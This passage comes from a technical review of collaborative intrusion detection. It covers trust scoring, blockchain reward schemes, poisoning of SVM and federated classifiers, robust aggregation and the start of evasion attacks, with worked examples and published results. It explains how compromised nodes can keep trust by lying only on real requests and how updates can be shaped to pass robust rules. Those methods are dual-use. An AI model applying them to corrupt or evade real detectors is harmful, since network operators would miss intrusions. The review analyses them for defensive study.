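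$$\text{trust} = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

A node's trust is the mean of a beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible long-run accuracy is, given the node's record. A node with no record starts at 0.5. A node with 18 correct answers out of 20 has a trust of 19/22, or 0.86, slightly below its observed accuracy of 0.90 because the record is short.

If the node then gives ten wrong answers in a row, its trust falls to 19/32, or 0.59, which is still higher than a newcomer's. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts each time a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9 from the first of those ten answers onwards, the 18 correct answers count as only $18 \times 0.9^{10} = 6.28$, and the 12 wrong ones as 7.21. Trust is then 7.28/15.49, or 0.47.

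Discounting old answers matters more for a node with a long good record. After 200 correct answers and no discount, a node would have to give 50 wrong answers before its trust fell below 0.8. With the 0.9 discount applied throughout, two would be enough. But the discounted counts never add up to more than 10, so trust cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92, and two honest mistakes in a row also push a perfect node below 0.8.

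A single trust score also mixes missed attacks with false alarms. If 18 of the 20 tests were harmless, a node that never raised an alarm would score 0.86 even though it detected no attacks. Keeping separate counts for harmless and hostile tests avoids this and gives the two error rates needed to compute the log-likelihood weights.

### Graded answers and the Dirichlet model

Many detectors rate how serious an event is instead of labelling it hostile or harmless. Fung and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 by its distance from the correct rating. Rating a threat too low reduces the score more than rating it too high, and a mistake on an easy test reduces it more than one on a hard test. The system then rounds the score to one of $k$ levels, ten in their simulations.

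The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution from two outcomes to $k$. Let $\gamma_i$ be the number of answers at level $i$, discounted for age, plus a small starting amount, and let $\gamma_0$ be the total over all levels. If level $i$ is worth $w_i$, then

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma_0}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\gamma_i$$

Suppose answers are scored at three levels, 0 for wrong, 0.5 for partly right and 1 for correct, and the count for each level starts at 1. A node that gives 4 wrong answers, 4 partly right ones and 12 correct ones has counts of 5, 5 and 13, so its trust is $(2.5 + 13)/23 = 0.67$. With only two levels, 0 and 1, the formula is the same as the beta formula.

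The model also shows how uncertain the trust value is, through its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\gamma_0 + 1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^2\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_0} - T^2\right)$$

In the example $\sigma$ is 0.083. A peer's answers count only if $T - 2\sigma$ reaches a threshold, which Fung and colleagues set at 0.8. This rule is strict enough to exclude the node with 18 correct answers out of 20, which has a trust of 0.86 but a $T - 2\sigma$ of only 0.72. With 180 out of 200 and no discount, $T - 2\sigma$ would be 0.85 and the node would pass.

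The system averages the answers of the peers that pass the threshold, weighting each answer by $T$. The weights all lie between 0.8 and 1, so the result is close to a plain average, and trust affects it mainly by determining which peers are included. Uncertainty also determines how often a node tests each peer. In the simulations, peers just above the threshold received about 20 tests a day and those just below it 10, while peers clearly above or below received two.

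### What the simulations found

In Fung and colleagues' simulations, trust scores separated detectors of low, medium and high skill after about 30 days. The team compared their Dirichlet model with an earlier scheme by Duma and colleagues, in which a newcomer could reach the 0.8 trust threshold within a day. Under the Dirichlet model, a newcomer needed four to five days of consistently good answers, or longer if the starting amount was larger.

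A harder test used 15 peers, some of which alternated between lying for two days and answering honestly for six. The team varied the share of these liars from zero to 80%. When most peers were liars, the older schemes could no longer detect intrusions effectively, but the Dirichlet model still did well. A node that relies on its own tests can ignore a dishonest majority, which would win a majority vote.

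Dishonest nodes that exaggerated risks kept more trust than those that played them down, because the scoring penalises low ratings more heavily. This suits an operator who fears missed attacks most, but it also lets a node waste analysts' time with false alarms.

The simulations drew each detector's answers from a probability distribution that depended on the detector's skill and the question's difficulty, so no detector examined any traffic. They also assumed that liars could not tell tests from real requests, and this assumption turned out to be the weak point.

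### Attacks on the trust score

In a betrayal attack, a node gains trust and then starts sending false information. The usual defence is to give older evidence less weight. Fung and colleagues simulated seven peers, one of which began giving false answers after 50 days of honest ones. The quality of the combined answers dropped sharply on the first day of the betrayal, which may be all the time an intruder needs, and then recovered as the dishonest peer lost its trust.

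The damage can be much worse when nodes also report on one another. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) simulated 16 devices, five of them malicious, that use beta trust to decide which devices approve new records. The malicious devices behaved perfectly for 25 rounds, then attacked together and used the trust they had earned to lower the scores of honest devices. Three defences based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, identified the malicious devices with an F1 of 0.11 to 0.16, compared with 0.48 for simply flagging all 16 devices.

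An attacker can also outvote the other nodes by creating many false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Fung and colleagues use a certificate authority that issues one identity per user and machine, and each identity must then earn its own trust. They expect this to take a lot of effort for an attacker with many identities. But copies of one good detector can answer the tests for all of them with little extra effort, so the certificates probably provide most of the protection, and they bring back a central authority.

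A node can erase a bad record by rejoining under a new name. The beta formula gives new nodes a trust of 0.5, so any node below that gains by rejoining. Certificates help against this too. Fung and colleagues put newcomers on probation, which lasted 30 days in one simulation. They ignore a newcomer's answers until probation ends, so an honest newcomer's evidence goes unused even if it sees an attack on its first day.

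Colluding nodes can praise one another and accuse honest nodes. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales first. Fung and colleagues propose the simplest defence, in which each node trusts only its own tests, although every node then has to gather its evidence separately.

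Padia and colleagues kept shared opinions and trained their programs to resist collusion. F1 against colluding devices was 0.50, 0.68 or 0.85, depending on the program. But one signal the programs received was the gap between the average trust in honest devices and in malicious ones. Only someone who already knows which devices are malicious can calculate that gap, so the programs would probably do worse on a real network.

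A node can also lie to only some of its peers. Li, Meng and Kwok (2018), in *Investigating the Influence of Special On–Off Attacks*, tested this in a simulation and on a company network of 26 nodes. The target node combined its own tests with reports from six partners. When the attacker told the truth to the target and four partners but lied to the other two, the target's trust in it stayed above 0.8 on both networks. When the attacker lied to three partners, the target's trust hovered around the threshold. The target had received only true answers by then, so it would be harmed only if the attacker later exploited that trust to lie to it.

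### Lying only when it is safe

Meng, Luo and colleagues questioned the assumption that malicious nodes always lie in *Design and Evaluation of Advanced Collusion Attacks on Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks* (2016). In their simulation, three nodes that lied constantly soon fell below the trust threshold of 0.8. When the same nodes lied at random half the time, two stayed above the threshold and the third dipped below it for a few days. On a real network of 25 nodes, none of the three random liars fell below it.

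Meng and colleagues attribute this result to tests making up only a small share of messages. That doesn't fully explain it, because only answers to tests affect the trust score. A node that can't recognise tests should lie on about half of them, and since a completely false answer earns little or no credit, its trust should fall well below 0.8. The node's false answers may have been only slightly wrong, or it may have lied on fewer tests than the description suggests.

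Nodes that give false answers less often are harder to catch. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a node that gives false answers on 10% of tests and answers the rest correctly has an average trust of about 0.83. An attacker needs far fewer false answers than that to hide one break-in.

The most serious attack is to answer tests honestly and lie only on real requests. In *PMFA*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2016) had malicious nodes collect and compare the messages they received to work out which were real requests. This can work if a node sends a real request to several peers at once but tests them separately. On both simulated and real networks, the malicious nodes gave false answers to real requests and remained trusted.

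Once a node can tell tests from real requests, its score no longer measures how it treats real requests, and sending more tests doesn't help. Tests drawn from a shared malware database seem especially easy to recognise, because a compromised member can presumably download the same database. Tests based on recent local incidents would be harder to recognise, but most nodes have few confirmed incidents to use.

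In *Identifying Passive Message Fingerprint Attacks via Honey Challenge*, Li, Meng and colleagues responded with tests that closely resemble real requests. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks against Insider Attacks via Trust Management* (2019), reports that these tests made simulated and practical networks more robust. It also reports that giving more weight to nodes with expertise in a particular kind of attack helped expose nodes that lie selectively and nodes that recognise tests. Neither defence stops an attacker from looking for differences between tests and real requests.

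### Rewards and the CyberNFTs proposal

Trust can also give nodes a reason to cooperate. In Fung and colleagues' network, a node answers its most trusted peers first, so a helpful node gets help quickly. *A game-theoretical approach to incentive design in collaborative intrusion detection networks* (Zhu, Fung and colleagues, 2009) designs incentives for nodes to help truthfully and not free-ride. Selimi and colleagues' CyberNFTs proposal offers tokens instead.

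The tokens are entries on a blockchain, a list of records that many nodes copy and extend together. Each block of records contains a hash of the previous block, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing an old record changes its hash and breaks the link to the next block, so the other nodes can see the alteration. The proposed system works as follows:

1. A node monitors its own traffic and makes a first classification.
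2. If the traffic looks suspicious, the node writes a report to the blockchain.
3. The node's account receives a token, called a cyberNFT, that marks it as the discoverer.
4. The node later sends its data to a few selected nodes that can run SVMs.
5. Those nodes update the shared classifier.

Selimi and colleagues say that consensus protocols, the rules by which nodes agree on new blocks, should weight the nodes' classifications, but they give no formula for the weights. An operator could use beta trust for the weights, but would still need tests or confirmed attacks to calculate it.

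Their estimate of the average time to react is

$$\text{MTTR} = W_q + T, \qquad W_q = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)}, \qquad T = \frac{D}{H}$$

Here $W_q$ is the time a report waits in a queue, $\lambda$ is the number of reports arriving per second and $\mu$ is the number the system can process per second. $T$ is the time needed to create a block, which requires solving a guessing puzzle. $D$ is the average number of guesses and $H$ the number of guesses per second.

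The prototype's sample blocks have hashes that start with five zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so finding such a hash takes $16^5$, or about a million, guesses on average. At 100,000 guesses per second, a block takes 10.5 seconds. If 8 reports arrive per second and the system can process 10, a report waits 0.4 seconds in the queue, for a total of 10.9 seconds. Requiring a sixth zero would raise the block time to almost three minutes, long enough for an automated attack to spread.

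The wait also depends heavily on the size of the network. If every node sends one report per second, the wait rises from 0.4 seconds with eight nodes to 0.9 with nine. With ten nodes, reports arrive as fast as the system can process them, and the formula no longer gives a finite wait. Selimi and colleagues have not tested the formula in experiments, and they concede that a single queue may not represent a peer-to-peer network accurately. They expect the system to slow down significantly as the network grows, and they rate its speed and scalability as low, compared with medium for a system that uses a server.

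A more basic problem with the rewards is that nodes receive tokens without any check that their detections are correct. When attacks are rare, even a node with an accurate classifier would earn most of its tokens from false alarms, and it would earn more by lowering its alarm threshold. Ownership of a discovery is also easy to fake, because a cyberNFT is a hash of an attack signature, and a trivial change to the signature produces a different hash.

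Delaying payment until an analyst has confirmed the attack would remove most of this incentive. But someone would then have to choose and pay the analysts, and the system would again depend on people whom all the node operators trust.

### What a ledger can and cannot prove

A blockchain can show that a node reported a port scan at 14:03 and that nobody has altered the report since, but not that the scan took place. The nodes that approve the record can check its format and the sender's digital signature, but most of them never saw the traffic. If they vote on whether the report is true, they are combining verdicts, so they can still share the same mistakes or collude, and the blockchain will store the result even if it is wrong.

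An unalterable record still prevents a node from later denying or backdating a report, and it lets every member calculate trust from the same history. It could also expose the attacker in Li, Meng and Kwok's experiment if that attacker had to publish its answers and gave two peers different answers about the same event.

However, once a test and its correct answer are public, nobody can use that test again. Published reports may also reveal private traffic or show an intruder which attacks the network has noticed. When all members trust one organisation, a signed log on its server provides much the same record without the delay of creating blocks.

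A few systems from 2025 and 2026 have been tested, and the closest to this use is *PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026), a federated detector for industrial networks. It replaces the central server with Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain that admits only approved members. Programs on the blockchain check each node's model update before averaging it with the others. In tests on CIC-IDS2018 and Edge-IIoTset with 20 participants, up to eight of them malicious, *PenTiDef* had higher accuracy and F1 than two other defences.

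That result supports the method for recognising bad updates, which compares the models' internal representations of traffic. It is weak evidence that the blockchain helps, because running the same checks on an ordinary server should produce the same classifier. Phan and colleagues also assume that fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

The other measured schemes, including Padia and colleagues' simulation, judge nodes and do not classify traffic. Another of these, *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026), uses blockchain-based trust for devices that share stored content. With 10% noise, it had a detection accuracy of 92.3% and evaluated trust in 0.49 seconds, compared with 86.7% in 0.58 seconds and 91.2% in 0.47 seconds for two older schemes. A blockchain-based trust score can therefore be ready in about half a second, far sooner than in the 10.9-second example, but these figures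 do not show whether such scores would help a network detect more intrusions.

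## Compromised nodes that corrupt the shared classifier

A compromised node that takes part in training can corrupt the classifier that every other node runs. Researchers call this poisoning. The attacker may alter the features or labels of the node's traffic flows, or send false model weights without changing the data. Some attackers want to make the classifier useless, either by making it miss attacks or by causing so many false alarms that operators ignore it. Others want it to miss one kind of attack and otherwise work normally, which is harder to notice.

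### How one training flow can move an SVM boundary

An SVM's weights are a sum over its support vectors. The penalty $C$ limits each flow's multiplier in that sum, but a linear SVM doesn't limit the flow's feature values, so one flow with extreme values can have as much influence as many ordinary ones.

Suppose a node trains a linear SVM on one standardised feature with $C = 1$. Ten harmless flows are at −1 and ten hostile ones at +1. Training gives a weight of 1 and a constant of 0, which labels all 20 correctly, and the objective value is 0.5. The node then adds one flow at 25, labelled "harmless", and keeps the scaling fixed. Under the old boundary, this flow has a score of 25 and a hinge loss of 26, so the objective value rises to 26.5. A weight of 0 and a constant of −1 give every flow a score of −1. The hinge loss is then 2 for each hostile flow and 0 for the others, so the objective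 value is 20. No other choice of weight and constant gives a lower value, so the retrained SVM labels everything harmless.

If the node had first capped the feature at 5, the false flow's loss would have been 6 and the original boundary would still have been the best. An RBF kernel also limits the damage, because similarity never exceeds 1 and a distant flow mainly affects predictions for flows close to it.

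Capping does not stop an attacker who stays within the normal range. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, were the first to demonstrate poisoning against SVMs. Earlier studies had poisoned only simple anomaly detectors. They trained linear SVMs on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, then searched for the one mislabelled image that would do the most harm. In the runs they show, adding that image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An ordinary mislabelled image did much less damage. Adding more poisoned images raised the error further, although results varied a lot between runs.

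The attacker in this experiment knew all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this generally unrealistic but point out that an attacker could use similar data instead. One image in 100 is also a sizeable share, equivalent to 1,000 flows in a training set of 100,000. An attacker who controls a node can easily supply that many. An outsider might too, since operators often collect training examples from honeypots, which accept traffic from anyone.

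### Poisoned data in a consensus SVM

In consensus training, neighbours exchange weights until they agree, so bad data at one node can affect them all. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, model this as a game between a learner, who chooses the weights, and an attacker, who alters training data at some nodes. The attacker replaces each example $x_{jn}$ at a compromised node $j$ with $x_{jn} - \delta_{jn}$. Let $J_H$ be the number of honest nodes and $J_A$ the number of compromised ones, and let $L_j$ be the total hinge loss at node $j$. The game is then

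$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \max_{\delta}\ \ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert^2 + J_H C \sum_{\text{honest } j} L_j + J_A C \sum_{\text{compromised } j} L_j(\delta) - C_a \sum_{j,n} \lVert \delta_{jn} \rVert_0$$

with the usual condition that neighbours agree on $w$ and $b$. The last term charges the attacker $C_a$ for every number changed, and a separate limit applies to the total squared change at each node. The learner's weights don't appear in that last term, so both sides are in effect playing over the same quantity. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Zhang and Zhu prove that a version of the consensus method converges to such a point on any connected network.

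They then measured the damage when an attacker compromised one of six nodes in two networks, each with five links. One was a star, with five nodes linked only to a central one, and the other was a chain. The table gives the average error rate across the whole network.

| Compromised node | Synthetic points | Spam emails | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 16.5% | 13.8% |
| Centre of the star (5 neighbours) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 46.7% |
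| Edge of the star (1 neighbour) | 35.5% | 39.9% | 41.9% |
| Chain, node with 2 neighbours | 36.0% | 41.7% | 43.4% |
| End of the chain (1 neighbour) | 28.1% | 36.6% | 33.5% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so the classifier is barely better than guessing when the centre of the star is compromised. Even the star's outer nodes are more dangerous than the ends of the chain, because their bad weights reach the centre in one step and every other node in two. Balanced networks, in which nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, did better on all three datasets.

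Error was slightly lower when every node had more links. With all six nodes compromised and the attacker's total budget fixed, the error on synthetic points was 44.2% when each node had two neighbours and 43.6% when every node was linked to every other. Three fully linked nodes had an error of 42.2%, and a single central SVM had an error of 41.7%. The gap between the central SVM and six fully linked nodes was wider on spam, where their errors were 37.1% and 45.7%.

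Zhang and Zhu also found that more training data makes a compromised node less harmful. Doubling the node's examples from 50 to 100 cut the error on digits from 36.1% to 31.5%, though more than half of that improvement also appeared without an attack. The attacker's budget stayed the same when the data doubled, but an attacker who can alter every flow at a node has no such limit.

None of the three datasets contains network traffic, and each node in the star and chain had only 40 training examples. On the synthetic points, the attacker's budget was large enough to move all 40 examples by about 1,580 units each, while the centres of the two classes were less than 3 units apart. A simple range check would catch changes of that size. The ranking of the nodes is therefore more useful than the error rates, and it suggests that an operator who can protect only a few nodes should start with the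 best connected.

Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries*, tested defences in four-node networks with one compromised node. In the first defence, a node ignores any neighbour whose weights differ too much from its own. With a well-chosen tolerance, an honest node did almost as well as without an attack. The compromised node did worse than before because it no longer received correct weights.

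Choosing the tolerance is hard. A loose tolerance let some bad weights through. A very strict one did worse than no defence, and it kept the nodes from reaching the normal result even without an attacker. It would probably also have failed in Forero and colleagues' test, because each node held examples of only one digit and depended on neighbours with very different data.

The changes in a consensus SVM normally shrink from round to round, so in their second defence a node refuses an update if its latest change is more than $\rho$ times the previous one. Setting $\rho = 1.5$ reduced the damage without disturbing normal training. Setting $\rho = 1$ slowed normal training, and with $\rho = 100$ the error under attack was higher than without the defence.

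### Why averaging is fragile

Federated averaging does not check the values that nodes return. Suppose five nodes return 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −9 for one weight. The average is −1.0, so a single node has reversed the sign of a weight that the other four put near 1.0. It could have moved the average to any value by returning a different number. The average is usually weighted by each node's number of flows, which makes the attack easier if the server accepts the reported counts without verifying them, because a compromised node can overstate its count.

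*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes the main alternatives. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything.

- The median rule sorts the nodes' values for each weight and takes the middle one.
- The trimmed mean drops the $\beta$ highest and $\beta$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. To be safe, $\beta$ must be at least the number of compromised nodes.
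- Krum keeps one node's model and discards the others. If at most $c$ of $m$ nodes are compromised, it adds up each model's squared distances to its $m - c - 2$ nearest neighbours and picks the model with the smallest total.

In the example, the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean with $\beta = 1$ is 0.97. With $c = 1$, Krum sums the squared distances from each value to its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and for 1.1, and about 198 for −9. Krum returns the value with the lowest total, which is also 1.0.

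All three rules need an honest majority, and their mathematical guarantees are weaker than they look. For the trimmed mean, the error grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}\left(1 + \frac{c}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

if each of the $m$ nodes trains on $n$ flows. With 20 nodes, four of them compromised, and 10,000 flows each, this comes to about 0.004. But the result leaves out a constant, and Fang and colleagues point out that a constant of 100 would satisfy the theory as well as a constant of 1. The proof also assumes a loss function of a simple bowl-like shape, which neural networks don't have.

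A server can instead test the updates on its own labelled traffic. In Fang and colleagues' version, it builds the shared model with and without each node's update and removes the updates that do the most harm. Measuring harm by loss worked better than by error rate, but the defence still stopped only some of their attacks.

### Label flipping against a pooled forest

In *BRFID*, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on intrusion data. They divided CIC-IDS2017 among three nodes. Each attack type went mostly to one node, but every node had some attack traffic. Before training, one node reversed the labels on a random share of its flows. Each node then trained a random forest of 100 trees, and the server pooled the 300 trees. The table gives accuracy on a shared test set.

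| Share of labels reversed | Pooled forest | Attacker's own forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| 20% | 0.9994 | 0.9982 |
| 40% | 0.9994 | 0.9765 |
| 60% | 0.9996 | 0.8433 |

The pooled forest hardly changed, because the 200 trees from uncompromised nodes outvoted the 100 from the compromised node. Even if all 100 misclassified a flow, at least 51 of the other 200 would have to make the same mistake to produce a wrong majority. Muallem and colleagues therefore conclude that the attacker mostly damages its own model, and that a server with a shared test set could spot the compromised node once the attacker reverses 40% of its labels.

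The result comes from a single run with one compromised node, and two such nodes would have formed a majority. The experiment did not use federated averaging, so it does not show how much harm the same node would do there, though the team expects the damage to be visible. The paper also does not explain why the attacker's forest still labelled 84% of flows correctly. If a node reverses 60% of its labels at random, most of the labels in any group of similar flows are wrong, and a forest trained on them should get most flows wrong.

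Random flipping is also cruder than necessary, since an attacker who wanted to hide one kind of intrusion would need to mislabel only that kind. Web password guessing accounts for 1,507 of the roughly 2.8 million flows in the dataset as first released. A model that missed them all would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, less than the 0.14 points the attacker's forest lost when 20% of its labels were reversed. The server can use a shared test set to detect this kind of poisoning only if it checks the detection rate for each attack type and has enough examples of each.

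### Attacks designed to pass robust rules

An attacker who expects a median or a trimmed mean will avoid sending an extreme value such as −9. Suppose five honest nodes return 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for one weight, so the median is 1.0. If two compromised nodes both return 0.6, the median of the seven values is 0.8. The false values are identical to one that an honest node sent, so no check on this weight alone can single them out. The shift is small, but the attacker can repeat it every round.

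Fang and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of such attacks. In every round, they tried to push the shared model away from the direction honest training would have taken it. Against Krum, this raised the error rate of a digit classifier from 11% to 75%. Label flipping had limited success against the same robust rules, which is another reason to treat the BRFID result as a test against a weak attacker. The study used images and medical records.

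Those attacks could draw on information from all the compromised nodes, and some versions assumed that the attacker also knew the honest nodes' data. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack that needs neither. The compromised nodes share a goal but never communicate, and they have no information about which rule the server uses. Each one estimates the normal range of updates using only the shared models it has received, then keeps its false update within that range.

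With 20% of nodes compromised, a digit classifier that was about 95% accurate lost 81 percentage points of accuracy under plain averaging. It lost 12 to 15 points under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that combines several models. Four other, more elaborate defences did hardly better than averaging, losing 79 to 81 points. FLTrust had the smallest loss, 7 points. Its server trains on a small trusted dataset and filters out updates that point in a different direction from its own.

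FLTrust depends heavily on its trusted dataset. On records of customer purchases, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when Mouri and colleagues made the mix of classes in that dataset more lopsided. In intrusion detection, a trusted dataset will nearly always be lopsided, because it can include only attacks that somebody has already labelled. This study did not test XFED on network traffic, where the losses may differ in size, but the attack does not depend on anything specific to images.

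### SecureDyn-FL

Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, designed a defence for IoT networks and tested it on traffic. A trusted auditor sorts the nodes' updates into clusters and measures how far each update $u$ is from the centre $\mu$ of its cluster. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d = \sqrt{(u - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u - \mu)}$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the updates in the cluster vary. For a single weight, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. The four honest values in the earlier example have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so −9 is about 141 standard deviations away. The auditor also compares each node with its own earlier updates, then accepts the new one, reduces its weight or rejects it.

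With clusters, an update can be normal for one group of nodes even if it is unusual for the whole network. Each node keeps a private classifier, fitted to its own traffic, alongside the shared one.

Federated learning is meant to keep each node's data private, but inspecting a node's updates can reveal that data. In one SecureDyn-FL test, an attacker who saw ordinary updates could tell with 82% accuracy whether a given record had been used in training. SecureDyn-FL encrypts the updates so that the server can still add them up, which cut the attacker's accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing. But every node has to trust the auditor.

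The team divided a reduced version of the N-BaIoT dataset among 20 simulated nodes. The dataset contains traffic from nine IoT devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE malware. In the hardest arrangement, half the nodes had only harmless traffic and the other half only attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the shared classifier.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | SecureDyn-FL |
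|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| Harmless flows labelled hostile | 0.986 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.960 |
| Hostile flows labelled harmless | 0.926 | 0.531 | 0.751 | 0.981 |
| Both kinds of false label | 0.839 | 0.480 | 0.470 | 0.969 |
| Exaggerated updates | 0.464 | 0.460 | 0.464 | 0.982 |
| Identical false updates | 0.460 | 0.725 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

SecureDyn-FL is the only method here that never fell below 0.96. Plain averaging performed very poorly when nodes sent exaggerated or identical false updates, but it handled false labels much better than the trimmed mean did. FLTrust, the best defence in Mouri and colleagues' tests, failed on several attacks.

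The scores near 0.46 and 0.53 are about what a classifier gets by giving every flow the same label. About 47% of the flows in the dataset are hostile, so a classifier that flags everything has an accuracy of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.64, while one that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.53. When harmless flows had the wrong label, the trimmed mean's F1 was 0.634, so its classifier was flagging almost everything. When hostile flows were labelled harmless, its F1 was zero because it detected no attacks.

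Soomro and colleagues assume that compromised nodes are a minority, do not cooperate and do not adapt to the defence, which excludes attackers like those of Fang and colleagues. Their text and tables disagree in places. In a second arrangement with uneven data, SecureDyn-FL has the highest accuracy without an attack according to the text, but in the table plain averaging is highest, at 0.980 against 0.974.

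### Honest nodes that look hostile

The trimmed mean's failure is probably related to how the team divided the traffic among the nodes. Suppose ten nodes have only harmless flows and push a weight to −1, while ten have only attacks and push it to +1. The mean and the median are both 0. If three of the harmless-only nodes reverse their labels, they look exactly like honest nodes that have only attacks. Thirteen nodes now push to +1 and seven to −1. The mean moves to 0.3, but the median jumps to +1, and so does a trimmed mean that drops the seven highest and seven lowest values, because it drops all seven honest nodes that had harmless traffic. This would explain why averaging did better, but it is a guess, since Soomro and colleagues do not report which updates the trimmed mean removed.

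Robust rules treat disagreement between nodes as a sign of compromise, but honest nodes also disagree when they see different traffic. Suppose password guessing occurs at only one of five nodes, which returns a weight of 2 for the feature that reveals it, while the other four return 0. The average is 0.4, so the shared classifier learns something about the attack. It learns nothing if the nodes are combined by the median or trimmed mean, which are both 0, or by Krum, which picks one of the four models trained without examples of the attack. Pooled trees have the same weakness, but the problem did not arise in the BRFID experiment because every attack type was spread over several nodes.

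A shared test set doesn't solve this either, because it measures how well a model fits the server's traffic. Hakim and colleagues' decision tree, trained honestly on one industrial network, wrongly flagged 56% of harmless traffic on another. If the server's test set came from that second network, an honest node with that model would look far worse than the BRFID attacker did with 60% of its labels reversed.

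Uneven data also helps the attacker, since false values are harder to distinguish from honest ones when the honest values vary more. The measured damage does not always increase, however. In Mouri and colleagues' tests, XFED reduced accuracy by fewer points as the data became more uneven, because the classifier was less accurate to begin with.

Filtering out compromised nodes has the same base-rate problem as classifying flows. When few nodes are compromised, most of the nodes that a filter excludes may be honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nodes are compromised, and a filter excludes 90% of those and 5% of honest nodes. It removes 9 compromised nodes and about 50 honest ones, so around 85% of the excluded nodes are honest.

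When a filter excludes an honest node, the harm can be hard to see in the overall detection rate, and an operator who watches only that rate might think the filter is working well. Suppose a network has 2,000 hostile flows a day, and 40 of them are attacks on pump controllers, a type found only in one node's training data. With that node's updates, the shared classifier detects 90% of the 40. Without them, it detects 20%. Excluding the node therefore means missing 28 more attacks a day, but the overall detection rate falls by only 1.4 percentage points.

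The excluded node can still use a private classifier, as SecureDyn-FL allows, so its own site may lose little. The other sites lose more if the attack later spreads to them, because their classifiers never learned from it.

Comparing a node with its own past helps when the node has always been unusual, but not when a new attack begins, because an honest node's updates then change suddenly, as they might if an attacker had taken it over. An operator could hold such an update back instead of discarding it and have an analyst check some of the node's newly labelled flows, though this takes time and requires the node owner's permission. If the labels are right, the server can add the update in a later round, and the analyst has also confirmed a new attack.

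## Attack traffic altered to pass as normal

In evasion, the attacker alters attack traffic until the classifier labels it normal, for example by changing the timing or size of packets. Unlike poisoning, this does not corrupt the classifier itself.

An attacker's chances of evading the classifier depend on what they know, what they can change and what they can observe. In a white-box attack, they have the classifier, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they have no copy, so they either train a substitute on similar data or send test traffic and watch how the classifier responds. In a grey-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the features but not the weights. An outsider usually learns little from test traffic, because the detector sends its alarms to an analyst, not the sender. An attacker who controls a node in a federated system has a large advantage, because the server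 sends that node the shared classifier in every round.

### How far a flow has to move

The linear SVM with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -1$ gives the hostile flow $x = (2, 1)$ a score of 1.0. Because $w$ has length 1, the shortest shift that reaches the boundary also has length 1.0. It moves the flow to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. Any further shift in that direction makes the SVM classify the flow as harmless.

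Now suppose the attack has to send a fixed amount of data, so the second feature must stay at 1. The first feature then has to satisfy

$$0.6\,x_1 + 0.8 \times 1 - 1 = 0$$

which gives $x_1 = 0.33$, a change of 1.67. If the attack also needs its full duration, this classifier can't be evaded at all.

Both weights are positive, so an attacker has to make the flow shorter or smaller to lower its score. Adding delays or padding, the easiest changes to make, would raise it.

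Most studies limit the change to each feature instead of the total distance. If every feature can move by up to $\epsilon$, the most effective change moves each one against the sign of its weight, and the score falls by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

In the example the sum is 1.4, so $\epsilon = 0.71$ is enough. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same idea to neural networks, using the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step several times.

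The formula also shows why classifiers with many features can look easy to fool. With 78 features that each have a weight of 0.1, moving all of them by 0.13 lowers the score by 1.0. If the attacker can change only ten features, each must move by 1.0 to lower the score by the same amount.

### Altering features and altering packets

An attacker sends packets, and the detector's own software turns them into features. Many studies skip this step and edit the feature values directly, which elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, call a feature-space attack. A problem-space attack alters the traffic itself, so it must obey the network protocol and still achieve its purpose. Changing the destination address, for instance, would send the attack to a different machine. The attacker also has little control over the server's replies. Some features limit others, as when packet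 counts constrain the number of bytes per packet (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026).

elShehaby and Matrawy score features from 0 (practically fixed) to 1 (easy to alter). The score is the geometric mean of five components:

- whether the feature identifies something essential, such as an address or protocol
- how many values it can take
- how many other features it is correlated with
- whether the attacker can reach it
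- whether changing it means altering the whole flow

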